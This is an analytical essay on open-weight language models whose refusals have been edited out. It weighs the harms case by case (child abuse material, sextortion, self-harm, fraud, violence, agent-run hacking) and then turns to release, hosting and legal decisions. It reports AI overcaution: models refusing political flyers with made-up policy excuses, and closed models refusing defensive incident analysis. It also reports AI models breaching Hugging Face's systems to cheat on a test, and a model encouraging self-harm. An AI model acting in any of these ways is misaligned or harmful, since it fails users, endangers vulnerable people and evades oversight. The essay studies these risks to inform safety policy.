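When scarce knowledge is the obstacle, an edited model is dangerous only if it has that knowledge and can convey it, so tests of knowledge and trials like those in biology can settle much of the argument. They settle very little when the knowledge is common, because many harmful requests aren't requests for information. Someone who asks for a sexual image of a colleague wants the image, and someone who tells an AI agent to break into a company's network wants the break-in. A person in despair may have no use for information at all, so if a refusal helps, it does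 so by interrupting them. Defenders of edited models often say that the information is online anyway, which is a fair reply to someone worried about a recipe but doesn't address these other harms.

In the earlier sum, $u_g$ can be large for such requests even though the model teaches the user nothing, because without the model the user would have needed a lot of work to make the image or would not have had one.

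### Sexual material about children

Child sexual abuse material is itself the harm, so a refusal to generate it prevents harm regardless of what people can look up. The refusal often protects a real child too. The Internet Watch Foundation, which runs Europe's largest hotline against such imagery, reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that offenders often use the faces or bodies of real children, including known victims of earlier abuse.

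The IWF recorded 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated material in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. Its analysts identified 8,029 criminal images and videos in those reports, 14% more than the year before. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. According to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), 65% of these videos fell into the most severe category in UK law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos analysts saw.

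These counts depend partly on where the analysts look and what the public reports. The IWF thinks the release of several open-source video models in 2025 may have contributed to the rise. Its analysts say they have seen offenders move from still images to video, but the IWF doesn't record this.

American figures need more care. NCMEC, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, first gave a total of 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, but 1.1 million of them came from Amazon and none of those were actionable. NCMEC's page later put the total at more than 400,000. Over 7,000 of these reports concerned users generating or possessing child sexual abuse material, and over 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it. A company can notice and report an attempt made on a model it runs, but not one made on someone's home computer.

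Most of this evidence concerns image and video models, which often rely on protections other than trained refusals. It suggests that people who want this material will use any tool that produces it, but it doesn't measure what happens when somebody edits a language model. A language model mainly contributes text. The IWF has found companion sites that offer explicit conversations with simulated child characters and can also generate images. Some people reached these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. A parent model with working refusals would decline such a conversation, but an edited copy probably wouldn't.

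Making the most realistic material still takes some skill, and IWF analysts describe methods that can take months to master. One offender quoted by the IWF expects an "uncensored AI agent" to make that skill unnecessary within a year or two. If he is right, an agent's refusals will matter more than they do now, because the agent will be doing work that the offender can't.

### Intimate images and harassment

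Much of this also applies to sexual images of adults made without their consent. The picture doesn't exist until a tool makes it, and the person it harms never chose to use the tool. The IWF reports that "nudifying" apps, which used to alter still photographs, can now produce sexual videos of anyone who has a picture online. AI Forensics found that the targets are mostly women.

A language model plays a smaller part, such as writing abusive messages or the threats that accompany an image. In 2025, NCMEC (2026) received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion, in which someone threatens to share a victim's intimate images unless the victim pays. That was up from more than 36,000 in 2024. The total doesn't separate out cases involving AI, which this kind of blackmail doesn't require. But the crime is already common, so a tool that saves blackmailers a little time on each victim could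 affect many people.

Refusals only partly protect people from threats and harassment. A model that declines to write a threat may still help with an angry message to a former partner, because people have innocent reasons to send one. Removing refusals matters most when the user says they want to frighten or humiliate someone.

### Suicide and self-harm

When the knowledge is already common, a refusal mainly protects the user. Someone in crisis who asks a chatbot to approve of a plan may be looking for permission or company rather than facts. A good response kindly declines to approve and directs the person to someone who can help. Even a delay can matter, because acute crises often pass.

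The evidence is thin, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of how a parent model and its edited copy respond to people in crisis. NPR reports that some parents have accused AI chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves, but it doesn't connect these accusations with edited models. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 encouraged self-harm even though nobody had removed its refusals, so a model can do this while still refusing many other requests.

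A careful edit may remove a model's refusals and leave its warmth intact, because the two are separate behaviors. A blunt refusal can also do harm if it ends the conversation with somebody who has no one else to talk to. But an edited model that goes along with whatever the user proposes no longer refuses when refusing matters most. A tester could check for this by giving the original and edited models the same simulated conversations and asking clinicians to rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

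### Fraud at scale

Fraudsters already know how to deceive people, but deceiving each victim individually takes time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one personal message in 10,000 brings in $500. On average, a message is then worth

$$\frac{\$500}{10{,}000} = \$0.05$$

Suppose a scam loses money when a person writes each message, because five minutes of work at $6 an hour costs $0.50. If a model writes each message for a tenth of a cent, the scam becomes profitable, and the fraudster has a reason to send a million messages even though he has learned nothing new.

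Refusals give the public some protection in this case, but it is weak. A dishonest payment reminder looks much like an honest one, so a fraudster who doesn't reveal his purpose can often get one from the parent model. It is harder to hide the purpose of a system that talks to victims and adapts to their replies, because its instructions have to describe its goal.

The forum user who wanted an AI model for scam calls asked how to get around its guardrails, so presumably the guardrails were causing him trouble. But there seems to be no official count of frauds committed with edited models.

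### Planning violence

Many violent attacks need no special knowledge, but a refusal can still prevent a model from helping a user turn a grievance into a plan, or from praising that plan. This protects the public and sometimes a particular person, such as a former partner. It may also keep the user from ruining his own life.

NPR reports that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence even with guardrails in place, which suggests that refusals gave incomplete protection even before they were removed. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, models refused only about a third of requests about knives, so many original models would have helped with those requests with their refusals intact.

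A model's encouragement may matter more than any plan it provides. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher who described edited models with a bubbly persona, asked NPR's audience to imagine such a model leading somebody with no other social connection "down a darker path". This is an expert's fear rather than a documented case, but it would apply even to a model with very little knowledge.

In April 2026, Hunter's research center showed edited models to members of the US House of Representatives. One member, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that people could use such software to build weapons of mass destruction. Showing that a model answers doesn't prove that the answer works, and scarce knowledge and skill are still the main obstacles to building those weapons. Such a demonstration is better evidence about ordinary violence, where even inexpert advice can do harm.

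### Computer attacks carried out by an agent

An agent is a model connected to tools that let it run programs and visit websites as well as write. If an agent can hack, its user doesn't need to know how to.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 shows how much of the work of a cyberattack agents can do. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of actions over a weekend, in which the agents collected credentials and moved through several internal systems. Hugging Face didn't know at first whose agents they were, and supposed that somebody had used either a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. OpenAI later explained that its models had been looking for secret information that would help them cheat on a test. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used a combination of models, including an unreleased one.

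The incident is weak evidence about refusals, because by OpenAI's account the models came up with the idea of breaking into Hugging Face themselves, so there was no request for them to refuse. But it is evidence that a model can do more than pass on information. A person with no technical skill could give a similar agent a target, and refusals might be the only safeguard within the agent.

The open-weight models of 2026 often have few refusals for an edit to remove. The unedited GLM-5.2 already helps with developing attacks, and gpt-oss never refused in OpenAI's hacking tests. If a developer trained a highly capable open model to refuse such work reliably, the first edited copy would make a much bigger difference.

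### Whether people would find another source

The strength of the usual reply, that anyone a model refuses can go elsewhere, depends on what the person wants.

A web page can't substitute for a tool that makes sexual images, but another tool can. The reply therefore holds for an offender who already uses a tool without protections, since he gains little from a second one, but not for someone who acts on impulse and uses whatever is at hand. For fraud, the alternative is to do the work oneself or pay someone else, and the invented example shows how that labor or expense alone can decide whether a scheme goes ahead.

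In a crisis, time matters as well as availability. Suppose that half the people whom a model refuses look for encouragement elsewhere, and that 60% of those are still in danger when they find it. Then the share whom encouragement reaches while they are in danger is

$$0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$$

If an edited model encouraged everyone immediately, the share would be 100%. The difference shows that a refusal can protect people even when many of them could find a substitute. It doesn't measure lives saved, because these numbers are also invented and people can come to harm without encouragement.

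Defenders of edited models can answer that people don't get one by accident, because installing it takes some effort. This argument works well for someone who installs the model to do harm, but less well for a teenager using a parent's computer, or for someone who installed it to write fiction and is in a very different state of mind a year later.

### Refusals that protect nobody

Some refusals have drawbacks and no clear benefit. The best recent evidence is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it.

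The Board sent its requests from Australia, mostly to computers in the United States, so the restrictive laws didn't apply to the person asking. Gemini 3 Pro still declined to write a flyer for a protest against the King of Thailand, citing the Thai law against insulting the monarchy. Other models claimed to have a general policy against criticizing named leaders such as Xi Jinping, then wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles. The Board found no sign that these policies existed and warns that a model's explanation of its own behavior is unreliable.

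One refusal, from Claude Opus 4, included a warning that protest materials could put people at risk. Protesters in some countries do face that risk, but they probably already know the danger well, and the warning hardly applies to a user in Australia. The Board used a small number of prompts and can't tell whether refusal training, the pretraining text or something else caused the pattern. Still, the result gives some support to Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's complaint that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable.

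Removing a model's refusals would fix only part of the problem. When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to tell users not to protest against restrictive governments, often because of the legal and physical risk. A model can keep giving that advice without its refusals.

### What Perplexity tested in R1 1776

Perplexity released R1 1776 in February 2025 to address a refusal problem in its parent model, DeepSeek-R1, which avoided subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of an investor who asks what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to Nvidia's share price and might not get a useful answer from DeepSeek-R1.

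Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, distinguish local censorship, which is peculiar to one developer's model, from ordinary safety refusals. They call it global censorship when models from many companies decline the same request, as they do for weapons or sexual material about children. To find examples of local censorship, they collected questions on sensitive Chinese subjects and dropped any that o3-mini, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B flagged as unsafe. They kept the roughly 10,030 remaining questions that R1 wouldn't answer properly.

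R1 openly refused only 2.7% of these prompts. It answered the other 97.3% with stock replies favorable to China, without the reasoning it normally writes first. A tester who counted only refusals would have missed nearly all the censorship.

To make R1 1776, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 user prompts in several languages that had drawn censored replies, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. It trained the model on factual answers but didn't say exactly where they came from. Perplexity then ran its own test on sensitive topics, along with mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. R1 1776 did about as well as Deepseek R1 on the benchmarks.

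Outside tests of R1 1776 gave mixed results. Naseh and colleagues gave it their 10,030 English prompts and found none of R1's censorship patterns. But BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* describes an independent developer's test in which R1 1776 refused many requests in Chinese. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also less willing to comply in Chinese than in English, so the political edit may not have been the only cause.

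Neither Perplexity's download page for R1 1776 nor The Decoder's account mentions a test on dangerous requests. The original R1 refused 85% of harmful prompts in the Jinx tests. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rates R1's built-in safety as moderate, roughly level with GPT-4o from May 2024, and warns that further training could compromise it. Llama-3.1-8B lost most of its refusals after training on harmless replies, so R1 1776 could have lost some of its own by accident.

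The choice of training prompts creates another risk. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China and found that o3-mini declined about 83% of them, because a large fraction were harmful in their own right. Training a model to answer every prompt in that set would remove much more than political censorship. It is unclear whether Perplexity's 40,000 prompts included any like these. Finding out whether R1 1776 is more dangerous than its parent would require giving both models the same dangerous requests, which takes little work compared with training R1 1776.

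The idea behind R1 1776 is still a good one. If people object that a model won't discuss Taiwan, developers can remove its refusals about Taiwan and keep those about weapons or children.

### When defenders need answers

Wrongful refusals can also leave people less safe. After the July attack, Hugging Face wanted to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. This required showing a model large amounts of real attack code, and according to Fortune, Anthropic's closed Opus and Fable models "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. It says the analysis took hours with AI, when it would usually have taken days.

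Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. That benefit came from open weights and would have been the same even if the closed models had agreed to help.

GLM-5.2 was the developer's own release, not an edited copy. The episode therefore supports having capable models with fewer obstacles to security work, but it doesn't show that anyone needed to remove a model's refusals to get one. Hugging Face says it is "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models, and advises other companies to have a suitable model ready before an attack.

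David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, claimed that Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He made the claim in a post on X while arguing against limits on American models, so the number needs checking. But his complaint about refusals is plausible, given what happened to Hugging Face. Hunter told NPR that police might use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks, which an ordinary model might refuse to do.

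### Where removing refusals makes a difference

The table assumes a parent model whose refusals mostly work. If the parent already answers, the edit changes little in any row.

| Harm | Is knowledge the limit? | Does the edit change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Largely, along with laboratory skill | Only if the model has the knowledge |
| Sexual material about children | No, though the most realistic images take skill | Yes for text; most of the evidence concerns image and video tools |
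| Intimate images and harassment | No | Yes for people acting on impulse; little for those who already have a tool |
| Suicide and self-harm | Rarely | Probably for some people in crisis, but nobody has measured it |
| Fraud at scale | No, the limit is mostly labor | Somewhat, mainly for systems whose instructions reveal the fraud |
| Planning violence | Seldom for simple attacks, more often for explosives | Probably for people who state their purpose or want encouragement |
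| Computer attacks by an agent | Yes for the model, no for its user | A great deal if the model is capable, but many current open models already help |

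## Deciding whether to release, host or restrict an edited model

The developer of a parent model decides whether to publish its weights. Whoever edits the model then decides which refusals to remove and who gets the edited copy. A hosting site such as Hugging Face decides whether to keep that copy where most people would look for it. Only the developer can act before anyone else has the weights, so its decision matters most for the most severe harms.

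### The developer's decision

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should ask whether the release would still be acceptable if the model refused nothing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, make this a condition of full release. The framework came out in November 2026 and is the joint work of Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models. It covers only open models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the best available, and it sorts them into three zones:

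| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously trained copies | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take extra measures | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users, or runs the model itself while it decides |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

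Under the framework, developers should set a lower limit on dangerous capability for open models than for closed ones. One reason is that a professional team can strip an open model's safeguards and publish the result for people who lack the skill to do it themselves. The limit also depends on how well society can cope. For example, if companies that make DNA screen their orders, a model that can provide some dangerous biological information is less of a threat.

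The yellow zone is the weak part of the scheme. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that most of the usual controls for such models stop working once the weights are public. Safety training still applies, but a few harmful examples can undo it. Releasing a model in stages gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't make the weights any safer when they are published. A staged release should therefore end in publication only if the model would qualify as green by then.

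Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 shows the difficulty. The framework presents its release as a good example of staging. Z.AI cited dual-use risks and first had vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Edited copies still followed the staged release. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. With its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. (Anthropic sells competing models, so it has an interest in such findings.) The framework doesn't say which zone GLM-5.3 belonged in, so readers can't tell whether Z.AI judged an uncensored copy acceptable.

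Google and Meta have said even less about copies without refusals. When the Financial Times and the security company Alice tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3, it answered a question about a chemical attack, produced code for stealing credit card details and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. Google replied, in The Irish Times, that removing refusals is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that its models undergo rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Google didn't say there whether it runs those evaluations on copies that don't refuse.

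Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses its open models before release and doesn't publish any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. This rule is reasonable for biological weapons, but it could still allow the release of a model that would help thousands of blackmailers. A developer may decide that the benefits of an open model outweigh such harms, but it should say so and publish how the model behaves with its refusals removed. Otherwise, people who edit the model will cite the developer's approval as if it covered their edited versions.

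If the model would not be acceptable without refusals, the developer can keep the weights private and sell access, or remove dangerous material from the training text and retrain the model. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing this material could leave a model "naive" and unable to detect when someone is using it maliciously. That is a fair concern for a company running a chatbot, but it matters much less for an edited copy, which would probably answer even if it recognized the user's purpose.

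### One model at two levels of protection

Anthropic offers one language model in two configurations with different safeguards, according to its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026). Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards in those fields. Anthropic's stated reason for the difference is that these fields are high-risk and dual-use, meaning that the same help can serve a defender or an attacker. Both configurations had reached version 5.2 by November 2026, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026).

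Much of Fable's extra protection is outside the model. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* describes the filters used with version 5, which came out in June. They looked for prompts about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and when a filter triggered, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the filters would catch some harmless prompts.

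Anyone with a paid Claude plan can use Fable, but access to Mythos is much narrower. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, which it runs with the US government. TechSpot reported that selected biology researchers also got access. Anthropic was then planning a wider program for vetted users, though an employee told Axios that there was no clear timeline (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). According to the September system card, vetted individuals and organizations can get direct access through Anthropic's trusted access programs.

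Anthropic also monitors how people use both versions. At launch it required 30 days of data retention for each, although paying customers could opt out with earlier models. It said the data would help it detect new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms. Its caution about hacking is understandable, since Axios reports that a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an attack on a disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

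Anthropic vets the users of Mythos but not those of Fable, which has filters. It would have no safety reason for this difference if danger depended on knowledge alone, as the no-new-knowledge argument tacitly assumes. In the harm sum, Fable's filters lower $a_g$, the chance that someone seeking harmful help gets a useful answer, and vetting lowers $N_g$, the number of such people who can ask Mythos. A public edited copy of an open-weight model has neither filters nor vetting.

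The comparison is still only loosely relevant to most edited models. Anthropic's policy reflects a judgment about risk and doesn't measure how much more dangerous Mythos would be in public hands. Anthropic also relaxes Mythos's safeguards only in certain fields and can close a customer's account, so Mythos isn't a model without refusals. Both versions are also far more capable than the small models that most people edit. A company can reasonably restrict Mythos and still think that an uncensored model on a laptop doesn't need similar restrictions.

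OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is a closer parallel, because OpenAI published the original model but kept its own copy without refusals private. That could mean it thought the copy was more dangerous, but a company might also withhold such a copy to avoid blame for how people used it. The decision made little difference for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, because Zhao and Dong published their edited copy of it the same month.

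### The editor's decision

Someone editing a model should first identify the work that the original model's refusals obstruct. A malware researcher needs a model that will discuss malicious software, and a crime novelist needs one that will write about murder, but neither needs help with pathogens. Removing every refusal may be less work than removing a few, but other people bear the added risk.

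Sometimes no edit is needed. SC Media reports that some security companies value uncensored models for testing defenses, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. Anthropic's planned program for biologists would remove only the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep those on hacking, while Mythos 5 does the reverse, according to *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the personal blog cozypet. A blog is weak evidence of Anthropic's plans, but giving each group of users only the answers it needs is a good principle for people who edit models.

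If the intended users are few and known, the editor can also run the model for them instead of publishing it. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann objects to restricted access in general. He told NPR that unrestricted models available only to the powerful "will lock in power structure forever". He is working to keep his tool for removing refusals available in case hosting sites take down models edited this way.

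This objection is serious because, under Anthropic's programs, a private company decides who counts as a defender, and a small charity or a researcher in the wrong country may find it hard to qualify. But the objection is about who should have power. It supports wide access to useful capabilities, such as analyzing an attack on one's own servers, and that access doesn't require a model that will also help someone frighten a former partner. The objection also isn't evidence that an unrestricted copy is as safe as the original model.

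An editor who does publish should test the copy first. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its post-training. Removing refusals is exactly such a change, so the parent's safety results no longer apply. The download page should give:

- what the edit was meant to change, and any other training the model received
- accuracy on hazardous subjects for both the parent and the copy
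- the share of harmful requests that each one answers, by subject
- how each responds to simulated users in a crisis
- the settings and number of attempts used in the tests

The harmful replies should stay private. Few publishers seem to go this far. Stokel-Walker found one who claims that an edited GLM-5.3 refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests. That figure shows how willing the model is to comply, but readers can't tell from it whether the answers are any good or which requests the model still refuses.

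### What hosting sites allow

Hugging Face's content policy doesn't treat every edited model as a violation. According to ConductAtlas, an independent archive of company policies, the policy restricts content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorized access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code (*Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*). It also prohibits sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without consent (*Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*). Hugging Face can remove a model, but it has also listed milder steps it may take when users flag one as high risk: making the model less visible, asking the publisher to make it private, or requiring people to request access.

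Much depends on what counts as "designed". In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an edited GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same publisher still had another edited GLM-5.3 on the site, with conditions that users had to accept. Other publishers were still offering models marketed for attacks, including one whose makers said they had tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer when he asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

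A rule about what a model is designed to do is easy to apply to one called a hacking tool but hard to apply to one called "unrestricted". If the host judges models by their labels, a publisher can comply by renaming the file without changing the weights. Labels matter a little because they help people with bad intentions find a model, but once someone has it, the danger depends on which requests it answers.

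Another clause, quoted by ConductAtlas, requires users to take steps before uploading a model to minimize the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The archive labels this as a rule for Australian users. If it applied to everyone, people who upload models with all their refusals removed would struggle to comply, because they have removed a protection against generating such material.

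Better-worded rules wouldn't be enough without enforcement. 404 Media reported in July 2025 that Hugging Face was hosting models for making images of real people despite its rules on consent. A year later, AI Forensics gave the nine most popular image-editing tools on the site an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for a topless version, and seven produced one. It found that only 3% of the tools it audited moderated their outputs, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. AI Forensics also set up its own tool to record requests, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. These tools run on Hugging Face's cloud service, which the company can control more than a downloaded file.

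GitHub hosts tools for removing refusals, but it bans projects that encourage people to use language models to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. To decide whether a project breaks this rule, GitHub may consider not only its name but also how its makers configured and marketed it, what they link to and what help they give users.

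GitHub is more permissive about hacking. It allows code for studying malware and software flaws, assumes that the people who publish it have good intentions, and restricts such projects only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. But it bans direct support for active attacks that are causing technical harm. The company told the Financial Times that code which could be used to develop malware has educational value and helps the security community. A general tool for removing refusals easily complies with these rules, since it has many uses and its maker doesn't have to mention a harmful one.

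Hosts could base more of their decisions on tests. Tech Against Terrorism says its benchmark costs $500 to run, so testing all 3,471 original edits in the 10a Labs survey would cost about $1.7 million. Testing the 100 most popular would cost $50,000 and would probably cover a large share of use, because downloads are concentrated among the most popular models. Hosts could then require identity checks for a model that gives detailed help with attacks, and leave one unrestricted if it only writes ruder fiction. They would have to apply the same decision to repackaged copies. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on an original model often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version.

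### The law on edited models

Under the EU's AI Act, an editor's legal position depends partly on whether they become the "provider" of a new model. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the Act's Code of Practice, they do if the edit significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The provider of an open model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft or tampering.

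Carefully removing a model's refusals barely changes its generality or capability, as with Llama-3.1-8B. Someone who edits a very capable model this way could therefore become a provider mainly because the edit changes the model's risk. An editor who claims that the copy is no more dangerous than its parent is thus also making a claim about legal duties, and needs evidence for it.

A rule based on how much computing an editor used would miss edits that remove refusals, because they can take only minutes on ordinary hardware. The amount of computing used is a useful sign that somebody has trained new skills into a model, but it is a poor measure of how many harmful requests the model will now answer.

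Rules on sexual images concern what a system produces. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports new EU bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from December 2, 2026. Engadget reports that the UK has also taken steps to ban apps that "nudify" people. Such bans will probably affect image and video tools far more than edited language models, most of which only write text.

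Tse and colleagues call it an open question who is responsible when somebody downloads an open model, removes its refusals and passes it to a third person who does harm with it. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through many hands in several countries, which makes accountability harder to establish. In China, a national cybersecurity standards committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. Such warnings would at least make it harder for someone who edits a model to claim they didn't know the risks.

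### A decision from start to finish

Suppose a developer is about to publish Heron, an invented open-weight model with 30 billion weights. It first removes the refusals from a test copy and trains the copy further in biology and hacking. In both subjects, the copy does about as well as the best open models available, and only slightly better than the open models of a year earlier. It is well below the level at which the developer thinks a model would meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer puts Heron in the green zone and publishes the weights with these results.

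A month later, a small security company finds that Heron declines much of its work on malicious code. It makes two edited copies, one with every refusal removed and one that answers more freely only on computer security. Then it runs the same tests on all three models, with these invented results:

| Test | Parent | All refusals removed | Security refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' ordinary tasks completed | 70% | 93% | 92% |
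| Hacking questions answered correctly | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Harmful hacking requests answered | 30% | 95% | 90% |
| Biology questions answered correctly | 75% | 74% | 75% |
| Requests about biological weapons answered | 4% | 96% | 6% |
| Simulated users in crisis whose plans the model endorsed | 2% | 30% | 3% |

With the broader edit, the model completes one more of the analysts' tasks in every 100. But its effective dangerous capability in biology rises from 0.03 to 0.71, and it endorses the plans of far more people in crisis. Even if Heron knows too little to help build a weapon, the company has no use for either change, so it discards the copy with the broader edit.

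The narrower copy still raises effective dangerous capability in hacking from 0.18 to 0.54, so it is more dangerous than Heron in the hands of anyone who would have accepted Heron's refusals. But another publisher has already released a clumsy edit of Heron that scores 0.30, so the company's copy would add 0.24 for people willing to find and run that edit.

The company guesses that 400 people a year would use a ready-made copy to seek help with an attack, and that a useful answer raises each one's chance of success by two percentage points. Publishing would then add about

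$$400 \times 0.24 \times 0.02 \approx 1.9$$

successful attacks a year. Neither guess has much behind it. If both are three times too high, the answer is 0.2, and if both are three times too low, it is 17. No test of Heron will narrow that range, so the company looks for a way to get most of the benefit without publishing the file.

It has 40 client firms that want the model. Letting all of them download it would be risky, because a single leak would make the copy public. If each firm had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be

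$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%$$

Thirty-six of the firms are willing to use the model on the company's own servers, where the company can check who they are and watch for misuse. The other four handle stolen passwords and confidential logs that they can't send outside, so they get the weights under contract, which lowers the yearly chance of a leak to about 4%. Restricting the weights disadvantages some defenders who aren't clients, and the company offers them the hosted version if they can show what work they do.

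The company publishes its test results but not the edited copy. It agrees to reconsider its decision if it wants to edit a more capable successor to Heron, or if somebody else releases an equally good edit, since withholding its own would then prevent very little.

Meanwhile, a hobbyist uploads a copy of Heron with every refusal removed to a hosting site and labels it "for research". The host runs its own tests and gets results much like those in the table. The developer's worst-case tests give the host some assurance about biological weapons, but not about fraud, threats or people in crisis. The host keeps the model available to adults who verify their identity, removes it from the list of trending models and applies the same conditions to repackaged copies. Determined users will find the file elsewhere, but these restrictions may deter people who are only curious or briefly angry.
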